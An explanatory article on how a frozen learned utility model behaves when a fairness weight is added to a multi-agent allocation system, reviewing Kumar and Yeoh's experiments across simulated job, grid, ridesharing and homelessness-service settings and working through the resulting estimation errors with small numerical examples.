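# How a fixed learned utility model degrades when a fairness weight changes which states a sequential decision system visits

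## What is a fixed utility model, and what does a fairness weight change?

Sequential resource allocation means dividing a scarce resource repeatedly, where each round of decisions changes the situation the next round starts from. Ride-hailing companies do it when they match drivers to passengers, and homelessness services do it when they assign places that become available. Many such systems rely on a learned model that estimates a decision's long-run benefit. If the operator later wants to spread those benefits more evenly, the easiest change is to add a fairness term to the decision rule and leave the learned model alone. The model is then a fixed utility model, meaning a learned estimate of long-run utility that nobody updates after the fairness term is added.

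The model's estimates come from a system that pursued only utility. Adding a fairness term changes the system's decisions and the situations it ends up in, and the old estimates may not hold there. In *Learning Fairness in Multi-agent Systems with Distributed-Evaluation, Centralized-Allocation*, Kumar and Yeoh (2026) compared several ways of making an allocation system fairer. They found that the version with a fixed utility model sometimes did worse than the versions that kept learning, and said the "likely" reason was a shift in the situations visited.

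### One job, four agents

This section introduces its terms with a small example based on JobAlloc, one of the test environments that Kumar and Yeoh built. Four agents compete for one job over 100 steps. Whoever holds the job earns 1 per step, and everyone else earns nothing. At each step, an agent either occupies the job or forgoes it, and an agent can take the job only if it was vacant at the start of the step. A handover therefore requires one "gap step" in which nobody earns anything.

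The *state* is everything about the present that matters for what happens next. Here, it is who holds the job and how much each agent has earned so far. An *action* is what an agent does in a step, and a *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, possibly at random with stated probabilities. If the next state depends only on the current state and the actions taken in it, the system is a Markov decision process. *Sequential Fair Resource Allocation under a Markov Decision Process Framework* (Hassanzadeh, Kreačić and colleagues, 2023) models fair allocation this way because what a supplier hands out now reduces the budget for every later request.

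Rewards that arrive later usually count for less. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the *discount factor* γ is at least 0 and less than 1. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) calls 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon, because it is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter. With γ = 0.9, the effective horizon is 10 steps.

The *Q-value* of an action is the expected discounted total of rewards from taking that action now and following a stated policy ever after:

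Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], starting from state s with action a.

If agent 1 holds the job under a policy that never makes it leave, and we ignore the end of the episode, staying is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The same action in the same state is worth less under a policy that will soon move agent 1 off the job, so a Q-value depends on the policy. With several agents, it depends on all of their policies. *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025) defines an agent's Q-value as an average over the behaviour of all the agents, even though the agent computes it from only its own observation and action.

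The last of the basic notions is the *state distribution*, which records how often a policy visits each state. Chen and colleagues give the discounted version:

d(s) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · P(the system is in state s at time t).

The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1. If agent 1 starts on the job and never leaves, the states in which agent 1 holds the job have a combined weight of 1, and the empty job has weight 0. If another policy leaves the job empty only at t = 4, the empty job has weight 0.1 × 0.9⁴, or about 0.066, with γ = 0.9. One change in the policy can thus give noticeable weight to a state that never occurred before.

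### The central allocator

Four agents that each follow their own highest Q-value would all claim the job. Something has to settle the conflict, and in the systems at issue here a central allocator does it. Each agent scores its own possible actions from what it can observe. The allocator collects the scores and solves an integer linear program, an optimisation problem whose unknowns are whole numbers. For each agent i and action a it sets xᵢ(a) to 1 if the agent gets that action and to 0 if not, so as to

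maximise Σᵢ Σₐ xᵢ(a) · Q(oᵢ, a),

where oᵢ is what agent i observes. Two conditions apply. Every agent gets exactly one action, and for each type of resource the chosen actions together use no more than the supply. There is always a null action that uses nothing, so a feasible answer exists.

With four agents and two actions each, there are 16 joint allocations. When the job is empty, only five satisfy the limit of one holder, because either nobody takes the job or exactly one of the four agents does. When somebody already holds the job, the gap rule leaves two allocations, one where the holder stays and one where the holder leaves. Larger problems have far too many combinations to list, so the allocator needs a solver. If the task reduces to pairing agents with single resources, the Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing in polynomial time.

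Kumar and Yeoh call this arrangement Distributed Evaluation, Centralized Allocation. Since each agent receives exactly one action, adding the same constant to all of one agent's scores raises every feasible total equally and doesn't change which allocation is best. An estimate can therefore be far off in absolute terms and still lead to the right allocation. Errors matter when they change the differences between scores enough to give a worse allocation the highest total.

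### Fairness as a reward

Fairness here concerns what each agent has accumulated. Write zᵢ for agent i's total so far, Z for the list of totals, n for the number of agents and z̄ for their average. Kumar and Yeoh use minus the variance in their main experiments:

F(Z) = −(1/n) · Σᵢ (zᵢ − z̄)².

Perfect equality scores 0, and any inequality scores below 0. The same framework can use other measures, such as the worst-off agent's total.

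Suppose agent 1 has held the job for ten steps and the totals are (10, 0, 0, 0). The average is 2.5 and the variance is (7.5² + 3 × 2.5²)/4 = 18.75. If agent 1 stays one more step, the totals become (11, 0, 0, 0), the average is 2.75 and the variance is (8.25² + 3 × 2.75²)/4 = 22.69. The *fairness reward* for a step is the change in F, here 18.75 − 22.69 = −3.94. If agent 1 leaves instead, nobody earns anything, so the totals don't change and the fairness reward is 0.

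Over an episode, these changes add up to the final fairness minus the initial fairness, because every intermediate term cancels. Hassanzadeh and colleagues use the same method with a different objective, the logarithm of a weighted product of utilities. The method gives a learning system a signal at every step, even though the goal concerns the end of the episode. The cancellation is exact only for an undiscounted sum. With γ below 1, early changes in fairness count more than late ones.

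The system must also divide the reward among the agents. With variance, each agent can take its own term of the sum. In the example, agent 1 receives −2.95, and each waiting agent receives −0.33 because it has fallen further below the average. To predict its share, an agent needs only its own total and the average across all agents.

The state has to include the accumulated totals, or the system could not tell someone who has just taken the job from someone who has held it for fifty steps. Keeping every past reward at full value is awkward because the total's range grows with every step. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, shrink the old total slightly before adding the new reward, so zᵢ becomes γₚzᵢ + rᵢ. They prove that the total then never exceeds the largest possible reward divided by 1 − γₚ. At γₚ = 0.995, the value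 they use in the job environment for the variance measure, a holder's total that starts from zero never exceeds 200, however long the episode lasts.

In practice, the agents' totals start at small random values rather than zero. Kumar and Yeoh call these warm starts, and they address a flaw in using low variance as a goal. When every agent has nothing, variance is 0 and fairness is already perfect, so the first agent to take the job lowers fairness by 0.19. A system that optimized only fairness would therefore do best by leaving the job empty for all 100 steps. Warm starts keep the system from learning that policy.

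### What β does to a decision

The *fairness weight* β, a number from 0 to 1, puts the two estimates into one score:

(1 − β)U + βF.

U is the estimated long-run utility of an action, and from here on F is its estimated long-run fairness reward. The allocator solves the same integer program as before, but with this score in place of the plain Q-value. At β = 0, it reproduces the *utility-only policy*. When β is above 0, it produces the *deployed policy*, which determines the decisions actually made.

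This example uses β = 0.2 and, to keep the arithmetic short, assumes that both estimates are exact and that the system looks only one step ahead (γ = 0). Each agent's total starts at zero and counts all past income in full. Agent 1 has the job and has earned 10. Another step on the job would raise the variance by 3.94, so staying scores 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3.94, which is just above 0. Leaving scores 0, so agent 1 stays. One step later its total is 11, and another step would raise the variance by 4.31. Staying now scores 0.8 − 0.86, just below 0, so agent 1 leaves. After the gap step, an agent with no income takes over, because its first unit of income reduces the variance. By the same arithmetic, the second agent keeps the job for 14 steps.

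Between agent 1's tenth and twelfth steps, its productivity stayed the same, but the penalty for staying grew with its lead, by 3/8 for each further unit earned, until it exceeded the wage. Even a small weight eventually has this effect. In this one-step version, any β above about 0.03 moves the first holder off the job at some point in a 100-step episode.

β is also a less even scale than it looks. Dividing the whole score by 1 − β changes no ranking and leaves U + ηF, with η = β/(1 − β). The multiplier on fairness is 1 at β = 0.5, 9 at β = 0.9 and 999 at β = 0.999. And the two terms come in different units, wages on one side and squared wages on the other, so β = 0.5 does not mean that fairness has half the influence. A given β can be mild in one environment and drastic in the next.

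### Three ways to add fairness

Kumar and Yeoh test three methods that share the allocator but differ in what they train. All three use a form of deep Q-learning, in which a neural network predicts Q-values and, after each step, training moves the prediction towards the reward just received plus the discounted prediction for the next state.

The *joint* method (JO, for joint optimization) trains one network on the blended reward, (1 − β) times the utility reward plus β times the fairness reward. The network outputs a single number per action that can't be separated into utility and fairness parts, so changing β requires training a new network.

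The *split* method (SO) trains two networks side by side, one for utility and one for fairness, and combines their outputs only when computing a score for the allocator. Both networks keep learning from the decisions made using that score.

The *fixed-utility* method, which the papers call fair-only optimization or FO, trains the fairness network and nothing else. U comes from elsewhere and stays as it is. In the experiments it was a network that Kumar and Yeoh had themselves trained at β = 0 and then froze. The fairness estimate moves towards

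r_f + γ · F(next observation, next action),

where r_f is the fairness reward and the allocator picks the next action by the full score (1 − β)U + βF. That detail matters. The future that F learns to predict is the one the deployed policy will bring about. U takes part in choosing that future, but its own numbers still describe the future as it was under the utility-only policy.

The split and fixed-utility methods use the same formula to make decisions. They differ only in whether U kept learning after β rose above 0, so the split method is the natural baseline for measuring how much freezing U degrades performance.

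### Why anyone would keep U fixed

One reason is that the operator may have no choice. *DECAF* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025), an earlier version of the same work, presents the method as useful when the utility function comes from outside. A company that buys its demand model from a vendor can often query it but not inspect or retrain it. Such a model is called a black box. In other cases there is nothing to retrain. Kumar's doctoral dissertation, *Towards Fair Sequential Resource Allocation* (2025), points out that an agent's utilities may be preferences that people supplied, for instance as rankings. Adjusting these utilities to suit a new policy would overwrite what people said they wanted.

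The fixed-utility method also requires less training. It trains one network where the split method trains two, and the fairness network may be the smaller of the two. Kumar and Yeoh train nothing in their incentives framework, because they consider extensive retraining impractical in many fast-changing or high-stakes settings. Instead, they add an action's existing Q-value to the agent's accumulated total and calculate how much the fairness measure would change. This takes little computation and works with many fairness measures, but both parts of the score then depend on one model, so a wrong Q-value distorts the fairness estimate as well as the utility estimate.

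Because U and F stay separate until the moment of decision, an operator can also adjust β in a running system and see how much each part contributes to a given decision. The split method allows this too, but the fixed model adds a known setting to return to. At β = 0 the fairness network drops out and the system behaves exactly as it did before fairness was added, which is valuable to an operator who trusts the old system. This assurance holds only at and near β = 0. If β moves away from the value used in training, F too describes a policy other than the one now running.

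### How the states change

When agent 1 takes the job first in the job case, it holds the job for all 100 steps at β = 0. At β = 0.2, in the one-step version, the system is indistinguishable from the β = 0 system for eleven steps, and then agent 1 steps down in the twelfth. The two systems are never in the same state again, even though they have the same environment rules, wage and utility model. At β = 0, agent 1's total keeps growing while the other three agents have nothing, whereas at β = 0.2 the job is empty and then a second agent starts earning.

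Training a utility model at β = 0 may still cover some of the later states, because training normally includes random actions for exploration. But those states will have appeared less often, and their learned values will reflect utility-only decisions from that point on. The allocator still queries the model in those states. An agent's observation includes how far it is ahead of or behind the others, so even a familiar situation, such as agent 2 on the job, can give the network inputs that were rare in training.

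None of this would do harm if the utility estimates covered only one step, because a step on the job yields 1 whatever comes after. Utility models in actual use estimate further ahead. The allocator uses their scores for the new states to choose the next allocation, which determines the following state, and then it queries U again. The fairness network F learns from the same sequence of states, so an error in U affects both the current decision and F's training data.

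## What happened when a fairness weight was added to a fixed utility model?

Kumar and Yeoh compared the fixed-utility method with the split and joint methods in five simulated environments. In one environment, the fixed model led to less utility and more inequality than the split method at the same β. In another, it did slightly better on both. In the remaining three, it led to lower variance but also lower utility.

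### Five environments and one frozen network

BiasedDM is the simplest environment. At each of 100 steps, a decision-maker gives one resource to one of five agents, and giving it to agent i is worth 0.2 × i to the decision-maker. Maximizing utility alone therefore means always choosing agent 5. Fairness depends on the share of steps in which each agent received the resource. These shares lie between 0 and 1, so their variance is tiny and the fairness weight β has little effect until it is very close to 1.

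JobAlloc is the single-job environment from the previous section. In Job, agents also compete for a single job, but on a 7 × 7 grid. The job is on the central square, four agents start in the corners, and each agent sees only the 3 × 3 block around it. Two agents can't share a square, so to hand over the job, one agent has to walk off its square and another has to walk on.

In Plant, five agents collect three types of resource on an 8 × 8 grid, and an agent earns a reward whenever it completes its set. One agent needs a single item to complete its set, and another needs four.

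Matthew is named after the Matthew effect, the tendency of early advantages to grow. Ten agents compete for three resources on a continuous square over 200 steps. Each resource adds 1 to an agent's total and makes the agent slightly larger and faster, up to a ceiling, so it reaches the next resource sooner. Four agents start larger than the rest. Once the allocator sends an agent towards a resource, the agent can't change course until it arrives. An early allocation can therefore affect which agents are fast much later in the episode.

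The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 20 units each. Kumar and Yeoh trained them for 1,000 episodes, or 200 in BiasedDM, and kept the version that did best in periodic validation runs. They repeated each combination of method and β five times. For the fixed utility model, they randomly picked one of the joint-method networks trained at β = 0. At that setting, the joint method learns from utility rewards alone, so the network is an ordinary utility model.

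### Results at the selected weights

For each method and environment, Kumar and Yeoh list detailed results at one value of β. The table below gives their figures, with the split method first and the fixed-utility method second. Lower variance is fairer. In BiasedDM, the variance and the worst-off agent's result refer to shares of the resource.

| Environment | β (split / fixed) | Utility (split / fixed) | Variance (split / fixed) | Worst-off agent (split / fixed) |
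|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiasedDM | 0.999 / 0.9995 | 63.65 / 63.38 | 0.0033 / 0.0022 | 0.12 / 0.15 |
| JobAlloc | 0.2 / 0.2 | 95.81 / 96 | 2.54 / 1.48 | 22.21 / 22.71 |
| Job | 0.2 / 0.2 | 88.63 / 61.68 | 13.38 / 4.59 | 18.13 / 13.13 |
| Plant | 0.8 / 0.8 | 99.38 / 94.89 | 6.75 / 4.99 | 15.98 / 15.74 |
| Matthew | 0.5 / 0.5 | 108.1 / 85.5 | 1.28 / 5.17 | 8.86 / 5.09 |

The system with the fixed model did clearly worse on Matthew, collecting 21% less utility with four times the variance, even though both methods used the same β and scoring formula. It still collected 80% more utility than FEN, which had the highest utility among the earlier fair-learning methods that Kumar and Yeoh adapted for comparison. Another of those methods, SOTO, had lower variance (about 3.3) but only half the utility.

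In JobAlloc, the fixed model did slightly better on all three measures. Its utility was higher by 0.19, about a fifth of one step's wage in a 100-step episode. Letting all four agents hold the job requires three handovers, which leaves 97 paid steps, of which the agents can share at most 96 equally. Both methods came close to this limit, so neither had much room to outperform the other.

The results in the other three environments are harder to compare, because the fixed-utility method had both lower variance and lower utility in each. One result is strictly worse than another only if it is worse on one measure and no better on the other. A system that gives up some utility for more equality has made a different trade-off, which an operator who cares a great deal about equality may prefer. The fixed-utility method might also reach the split method's result at a lower β, in which case freezing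 the model has only changed what a given β means.

A single pair of points can't rule out that the fixed-utility method is inferior, either. In Job, it had 30% less utility than the split method and about a third of the variance. If the split method at some higher β could bring variance down to 4.59 while keeping utility above 61.68, the fixed-utility result would be inferior. Settling this requires comparing each method's whole Pareto front, meaning all the results where neither measure can improve without worsening the other.

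Variance also makes the Job result look better than it was for the agents. With the fixed model, the average agent earned 15.4, less than the 18.13 that the worst-off agent earned under the split method. Variance fell partly because there was less to divide. An operator who judged fairness by the worst-off agent's total would conclude that the fixed model did worse on both utility and fairness in Job and, by a narrow margin, in Plant. BiasedDM would still be a trade-off.

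Kumar and Yeoh said they chose the listed values of β by picking the model that maximized 0.1 × utility − 0.9 × variance. In BiasedDM, giving everything to agent 5 yields a utility of 100 and a variance of 0.16, for a score of 9.86, while the split method's listed result scores only 6.36. Applied literally, the rule would have favoured a β near 0, so they probably did some rescaling first. In a chart of the same models, they multiply BiasedDM's variance by 10,000. The rows are better read as sample points from each method than as each method's best result.

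Taken at face value, the same score ranks the fixed-utility method ahead of the split method in JobAlloc, Job and Plant. The split method is well ahead in Matthew, by 9.66 to 3.90, and slightly ahead in BiasedDM. The ranking in Job and Plant therefore depends on the weight given to variance, but no positive weights would reverse the result in Matthew.

### What happened between low and high β

Kumar and Yeoh also trained models at one β and ran them at others. With both methods, raising β made the system fairer and lowering it raised utility. The change was much sharper with the fixed model. In all five environments, the system moved from mostly pursuing utility to mostly pursuing fairness over a narrower range of β than with the split method.

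If most of the change happens within a narrow range of β, a small adjustment to a running system can have a large effect, and intermediate trade-offs are hard to hit. However, as β rose, variance began to fall before utility did, so each method offered some fairness with little loss of utility.

At intermediate β, five runs of the fixed-utility method with the same settings could also end up with quite different levels of utility and variance. In some environments, the method fell short of the Pareto front in this range. Kumar and Yeoh note this shortfall in their appendix and conclude that a tuned utility model helps, but in the main text they credit the fixed-utility method with covering the entire front from only a few trained models.

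The sharp switch and the wide spread may be related. If each run switches at a slightly different β, some runs near the switch still optimize for utility while others already optimize for fairness. Their average can lie below the front even when no single run does.

In JobAlloc, for example, one agent that never leaves earns 100, which gives a variance of 1,875. Four equal turns give a utility of 96 and a variance of 0. Both results are on the front. If three of five runs produce the first result and two produce the second, the average is a utility of 98.4 and a variance of 1,125. A single handover halfway through the episode would give higher utility and lower variance than that average, at 99 and about 613.

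Each point in Kumar and Yeoh's main plot is an average over five models, so some of the shortfall at intermediate β could come from averaging runs with different results. That part of the shortfall wouldn't show that the typical run made poor decisions. The variation would still be a drawback, because an operator who trains one model can't know in advance which kind of result it will give.

### The "likely" explanation

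Kumar and Yeoh say the weaker results are "likely due to out-of-distribution transitions", meaning steps from one state to the next that are unlike those in the training data. They reason that a larger β shifts the state distribution further, which degrades the fixed model's utility estimates. They expect the problem to be worse in more complicated environments and with poor black-box models.

Kumar and Yeoh kept the same explanation across versions of the paper but changed their description of when the fixed-utility method falls below the Pareto front. In the first version, from February 2025, they wrote that this happens "in some cases". They presented a three-page version in May 2025 at AAMAS, a conference on multi-agent systems. In the full paper at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, in June 2026, they wrote that it happens "in complicated environments (e.g.,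 Matthew)".

The new wording fits the explanation better because it places the shortfall where distribution shift should do the most harm. However, both versions have the same table of results, so the change is a new reading of old data, and only a partly convincing one. The 2026 paper ranks the environments from simplest to most complex as BiasedDM, JobAlloc, Job, Plant and Matthew. At the listed settings, the fixed model's utility relative to the split method was 0.4% lower in BiasedDM, very slightly higher in JobAlloc, 30% lower in Job, 5% lower in Plant and 21% lower in Matthew. The differences were smallest in the two simplest environments, but the fixed model lost more utility in Job than in either of the two more complex environments.

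Neither version reports directly measuring the error in the utility estimates. Such a measurement would compare the utility the model predicted in the states the deployed policy visited with the utility the agents later collected there. The appendices contain proofs, training details, results for other fairness measures and tests at other values of β, but all the results concern the whole system's performance. Kumar's dissertation has a chapter on this work, but none of the chapter's section headings mentions a test of the utility estimates. Kumar and Yeoh have released the code for their environments and experiments, so other researchers could make the comparison.

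Kumar and Yeoh report the shortfall at intermediate values of β, although the worst results might be expected near β = 1 if a larger β causes a larger shift in the visited states. The scoring formula may explain this. It gives the utility estimate a weight of 1 − β, so as β approaches 1, the estimate's errors may grow but have less effect on the decision, and at β = 1 they have none. Harm from bad utility estimates should therefore be greatest at intermediate values.

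Under the formula, β = 0 and β = 1 also serve as controls that need no new experiment. At β = 1, the fixed-utility and split methods both decide by the fairness network alone and train it in the same way. At β = 0, both decide by a network trained only on utility. Any gap between the methods at these two values must therefore come from chance differences between runs, and a gap at intermediate values of β is persuasive only if it is clearly larger.

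### Other possible causes

Another possible explanation is the random choice of utility model. Kumar and Yeoh refer to "the utility model" in the singular, which suggests that all five runs in an environment used the same network. If so, an unlucky choice would have affected every run without showing up in the error bands, which would reflect only differences between fairness networks. Repeating the experiment with each of the other networks trained at β = 0 would show how much the choice mattered.

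A network can also perform well at β = 0 and poorly at β = 0.5 even if the states it evaluates don't change. At β = 0, the decision depends only on which allocation has the highest total value. Suppose one network values staying on the job at 10 and leaving at 8, while another values them at 10 and 3. Both keep the agent on the job at β = 0. Once fairness enters the score, the agent leaves under the first network when the fairness advantage of leaving, multiplied by β/(1 − β), exceeds 2, and under the second when it exceeds 7. At most one of these margins can be correct, and with a fairness weight, an error in the margin can change the decision even in familiar states.

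Five runs are also few for a method whose results vary this much. If the runs are roughly normally distributed, a 95% confidence interval for the average of five extends about 1.24 standard deviations either way, which is wider than the one-standard-deviation bands that Kumar and Yeoh plot. Their results table gives no spread. The fourfold difference in variance in Matthew may well be real, but the table alone can't establish it, and certainly can't establish that the fixed model is better in JobAlloc.

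The choice of β values may also have disadvantaged the fixed-utility method. When behaviour changes sharply with β, the best compromise may lie between two of the values tested. The split method changes more gradually, so it loses less from a coarse search. A finer search around the sharp change would test this with little extra computation, since the fixed-utility method can run at a new β without retraining.

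Finally, the utility estimates may be wrong even in states that training covered well, because they are based on the assumption that later decisions will be made on utility alone. The phrase "out-of-distribution" does not single out this problem. The split method's utility network was trained on both the new states and the new decisions, so its advantage in Matthew could come from either, and the comparison can't separate them.

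Distribution shift is still plausible despite these alternatives. It would explain why results were poor in Matthew, where early allocations change later speeds, but good in JobAlloc. However, several of the alternatives would also produce a shortfall at intermediate β, so we can't tell from these results which explanation is right.

### GIFF: using the same estimates twice

Kumar and Yeoh's incentives framework, GIFF (AAMAS 2026), relies even more on fixed estimates. It derives its fairness estimate from the existing Q-values and has no trained fairness network.

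An action's fairness gain, ΔF, is the change in the fairness measure that results from adding its Q-value to the agent's total. GIFF also calculates the average gain if the other agents able to take the same action took it instead. The difference between the two, written A here, is negative when the resource would do more for fairness in someone else's hands. The final score of action a is

(1 − β)Q(a) + β[ΔF(a) + δ · A(a) · (Q(a) − Q_min)],

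where Q_min is the agent's lowest Q-value among its actions and δ sets the strength of the correction.

Q-values enter every part of this formula, and an error in them can push the parts in opposite directions. Suppose two agents have totals of 10 and 4, so the variance is 9. An action would actually bring the poorer agent 6, which would equalize the totals and raise fairness by 9. If the model predicts 12 instead, GIFF computes totals of 10 and 16, which also have a variance of 9, so the fairness gain comes out as 0. The error raises the utility term by 6 and lowers the estimated fairness gain by 9.

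The assumptions behind Kumar and Yeoh's theorems about GIFF exclude this problem. For four fairness measures, including variance, they prove that the sum of the agents' separately calculated gains never exceeds the true joint gain. They also prove that raising β never lowers this sum for the chosen allocation. The first result requires Q-values that predict each agent's gain perfectly. The second concerns a single round with fixed starting totals, so it doesn't cover the later states that a higher β leads to. In a longer version of the paper, Kumar and Yeoh acknowledge that real Q-values are long-term estimates with errors, and say they set this issue aside to analyse the framework itself. They take GIFF's strong experimental results as a sign that its properties hold in practice.

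Kumar and Yeoh tested the single-job contest with two fairness measures that rise whenever anyone earns more, so ΔF alone would never make the holder leave. With the correction on, a search over β and δ found policies close to the ideal of 24 paid steps each. This agrees with the JobAlloc result above that fixed estimates can be good enough in a simple environment. However, the search scored each setting by its actual outcome, so it could also compensate for Q-values that were too high or too low overall.

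### A thousand vehicles in Manhattan

In the much larger ridesharing test, Kumar and Yeoh simulated 1,000 vehicles in Manhattan using real passenger requests from 8 a.m. to noon. Passengers could share a vehicle, and the allocator matched groups of passengers to vehicles using Q-value models trained in earlier work. Fairness to passengers meant similar service rates for different pairs of origin and destination neighbourhoods, while fairness to drivers meant giving them similar numbers of trips.

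The main comparison was with Simple Incentives (SI), a method Kumar, Vorobeychik and Yeoh published in 2023. SI adds a bonus to a trip's score if the trip helps a group or driver below the average, and applies a penalty if it helps one above the average. A variant called SI(+) keeps the bonuses but drops the penalties. SI, SI(+) and GIFF all used the same fixed Q-values.

GIFF balanced fairness and service better than SI for both passengers and drivers. For passengers, SI(+) did slightly better than SI, and GIFF matched it when Kumar and Yeoh removed GIFF's penalties too. For drivers, raising the fairness weight in SI(+) eventually made the variance in trips per driver larger than it was with no fairness term, while GIFF kept reducing that variance as the weight rose.

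Kumar and Yeoh describe the instability as a drawback of the SI(+) heuristic and do not claim that the fairness weight ruined the fixed model's estimates. The removal of penalties is an obvious possible cause, because it is the difference between SI(+) and SI. GIFF also relied on the same fixed Q-values without the reversal, so freezing the model can't be enough to cause it. Bad estimates could still have contributed, since SI(+) may have led the vehicles into states that GIFF avoided, but the experiment provides no evidence either way.

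The simulator does count actual trips and passengers served, so poor estimates could show up as poor service. But there is no version with a retrained utility model, so a fall in service at a higher β could come from trading service for fairness, from worse estimates, or from both.

### Homelessness services

For the homelessness test, Kumar and Yeoh used records of 13,940 households from a dataset that Kube, Das and Fowler studied in 2019. Each household could receive one of four services: emergency shelter, transitional housing, rapid rehousing or prevention. A statistical model had predicted the probability that each household would return to homelessness after each service. GIFF used the negative of this probability as the utility. An allocator then assigned households to services in 30-day batches, with the total number of places for each service set to its historical level.

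Kumar and Yeoh ran the test 38 times, each time grouping the households by a different feature, such as race or family size. They aimed to make the average predicted risk of return similar across groups, as measured by the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality. GIFF reduced the coefficient by 60% for 90% of the features. It was also more consistent than SI-X, a version of Simple Incentives that they adapted for this task.

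This test can't reveal degraded estimates, because it uses the same predictions to make decisions and to score them. Suppose the model gives a household a 30% risk of return after rapid rehousing when the true risk is 45%. The allocator uses 30% when it assigns the service, and the evaluation uses 30% afterwards, so the error never appears in the results, however large it is. The 38 groupings test whether GIFF works under many definitions of a group, but they can't reveal the error either, since they all rely on the same households and predictions.

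The setting also lacks most of the feedback found in Matthew. Households arrive on their historical dates regardless of earlier allocations, and the predictions were complete before the test began. A fairness weight changes the groups' running averages and therefore who gets which service. It may give households services that similar households seldom received in the past, so the predictions for them would rest on fewer comparable cases. To detect any resulting errors, researchers would need the real outcomes of households that received the reassigned services, or at least predictions from a second model not used in the decisions.

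## Does the model assume future decisions that will no longer be made?

A utility estimate can be wrong even in a state that came up in every training episode, because a Q-value depends on the policy that makes the later decisions. For an allocation a in state s, followed by policy π, it satisfies

Q_π(s, a) = E[r + γ · Q_π(s′, π(s′))],

where s′ is the next state. For a given allocation, the fairness weight changes neither r nor the chances of reaching each s′. It changes π(s′), the decision in the next state, and every decision after that. The fixed model learned its values with the utility-only policy in that place. Once the deployed policy decides differently, the estimate counts income from decisions that nobody will make. This is *continuation error*: the estimate assumes future decisions other than those the deployed policy will make.

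More data from the old policy can't correct this error. Even if training at β = 0 ran forever and found the exact value of every allocation in every state under the utility-only policy, those values would still be wrong for the deployed policy. Random exploration doesn't help either, because Kumar and Yeoh's training values a next state by the allocator's best allocation there, and at β = 0 that is the allocation with the highest utility.

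The existing theory covers only the case γ = 0, where the forecast drops out of the equation. Kumar and Yeoh prove that, with perfect estimates and γ = 0, raising β in the split method never makes the chosen allocation less fair in that step. Their proof compares scores within a single state, so it would also work for a fixed model. For γ above 0, they rely on their experiments.

### Two agents and one job

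A smaller version of JobAlloc shows the size of the error. Agents A and B share one job that pays 1 per step, the discount factor is 0.9, and each handover leaves the job empty for one step. A is about to work. At β = 0, A keeps the job permanently. Now suppose a fairness weight makes the agents alternate, so that A works for one step, the job is empty for one step, B works for one step, the job is empty for another step, and the cycle repeats.

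Under alternation, A earns at steps 0, 4, 8 and so on, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.9⁴) = 2.91. B earns the same wages two steps later, so B's value is 0.81 times A's.

| Later decisions | Value to A | Value to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A keeps the job | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| A and B alternate | 2.91 | 2.36 | 5.26 |

An exact utility-only model gives the values in the top row even when the system is alternating. It overstates the total by 4.74, the discounted value of the wages lost in the empty steps. A's value is more than three times too high. B's is 0, although B will earn nearly as much as A.

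If the utility-only policy maximizes total utility, an exact model of it never understates the total, because no other policy can achieve more. For a single agent, the error can go either way. In a fair system, the model will tend to overestimate utility for agents who did well under the utility-only policy and underestimate it for those who didn't.

Inflated values may not affect the allocator's choices, since these depend only on differences between scores. When A has just worked a step, the fixed model's value for staying is 10. Its value for leaving is 9, because the job is empty for one step before somebody takes it and keeps it. A handover is therefore worth 1.00 less than staying.

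Under alternation, A will leave soon anyway, so the decision affects only when. Leaving now produces the wages 0, 1, 0, 1, …, and leaving one step later produces 1, 0, 1, 0, …. The difference is 1 − 0.9 + 0.81 − …, or 0.53. The fixed model's estimate of this loss is nearly twice as large because it treats the empty step as avoidable.

Suppose the fairness estimate favours leaving by 1. The allocator makes the handover when β × 1 exceeds (1 − β) times the loss in utility. With the correct loss of 0.53, that happens once β passes about 0.34, but with the fixed model's loss of 1.00, β has to pass 0.50.

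Single-step turns are an extreme case, and longer turns reduce the error in the predicted total. If each agent works ten steps before handing over, the true total is 9.49, and the fixed model's prediction of 10 is only 5% too high. But the true loss from leaving now rather than one step later falls to 0.15, while the fixed model's estimate is still 1.00. A check of the predicted totals would find almost nothing wrong, even though the estimate that decides the handover is nearly seven times too large.

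The error in this example delays the switch, but the system can still reach the fair pattern. In JobAlloc, the fairness penalty for staying keeps growing with the holder's lead, so it eventually outweighs even an overestimated loss from a handover. This is consistent with the fixed model's near-ideal result there. Late handovers do little harm in a 100-step episode, provided the four turns are about equally long. They would do more harm in an environment where the chance to correct an inequality soon passes.

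The example makes an important simplification by letting the allocator compare what both agents together would earn. Kumar and Yeoh's agents each score their own actions and ignore what the others do. While A holds the job, B's only permitted action is to forgo it, so B's score is the same whether A stays or leaves, and the decision depends only on A's scores.

An exact utility-only model then values staying at 10 for A, and leaving at 9 times the probability that A gets the job back. Its estimate of the utility A loses by leaving is therefore between 1 and 10, depending on who took empty jobs during training. Under alternation, the correct loss for A is 0.79. The split method must also decide from A's scores alone, so both methods share that limitation, but the fixed model's additional error may be much larger than the comparison of totals suggests.

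### Learning about the decisions actually made

The same problem arose two decades earlier in systems that pursue several goals at once. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars (2003) studied a design in which each of several subagents has its own reward and learns its own Q-values. A central arbitrator adds these values and picks the action with the highest sum. The score (1 − β)U + βF has this form, with utility and fairness as the two parts.

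Whether the design works depends on how each part learns. Two standard rules differ only in what they take the next action to be. In Sarsa, part j moves its estimate towards

r_j + γ · Q_j(s′, a′),

where a′ is the action the whole system takes next. In Q-learning, it moves towards

r_j + γ · max over a of Q_j(s′, a),

which uses the action that would be best for part j alone. Russell and Zimdars showed that with Sarsa the summed values lead to a globally optimal policy, and that with Q-learning they lead to suboptimal behaviour. Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, give the reason plainly: no part controls what the system does. A Q-learning part values the future as if it did, which biases the sum.

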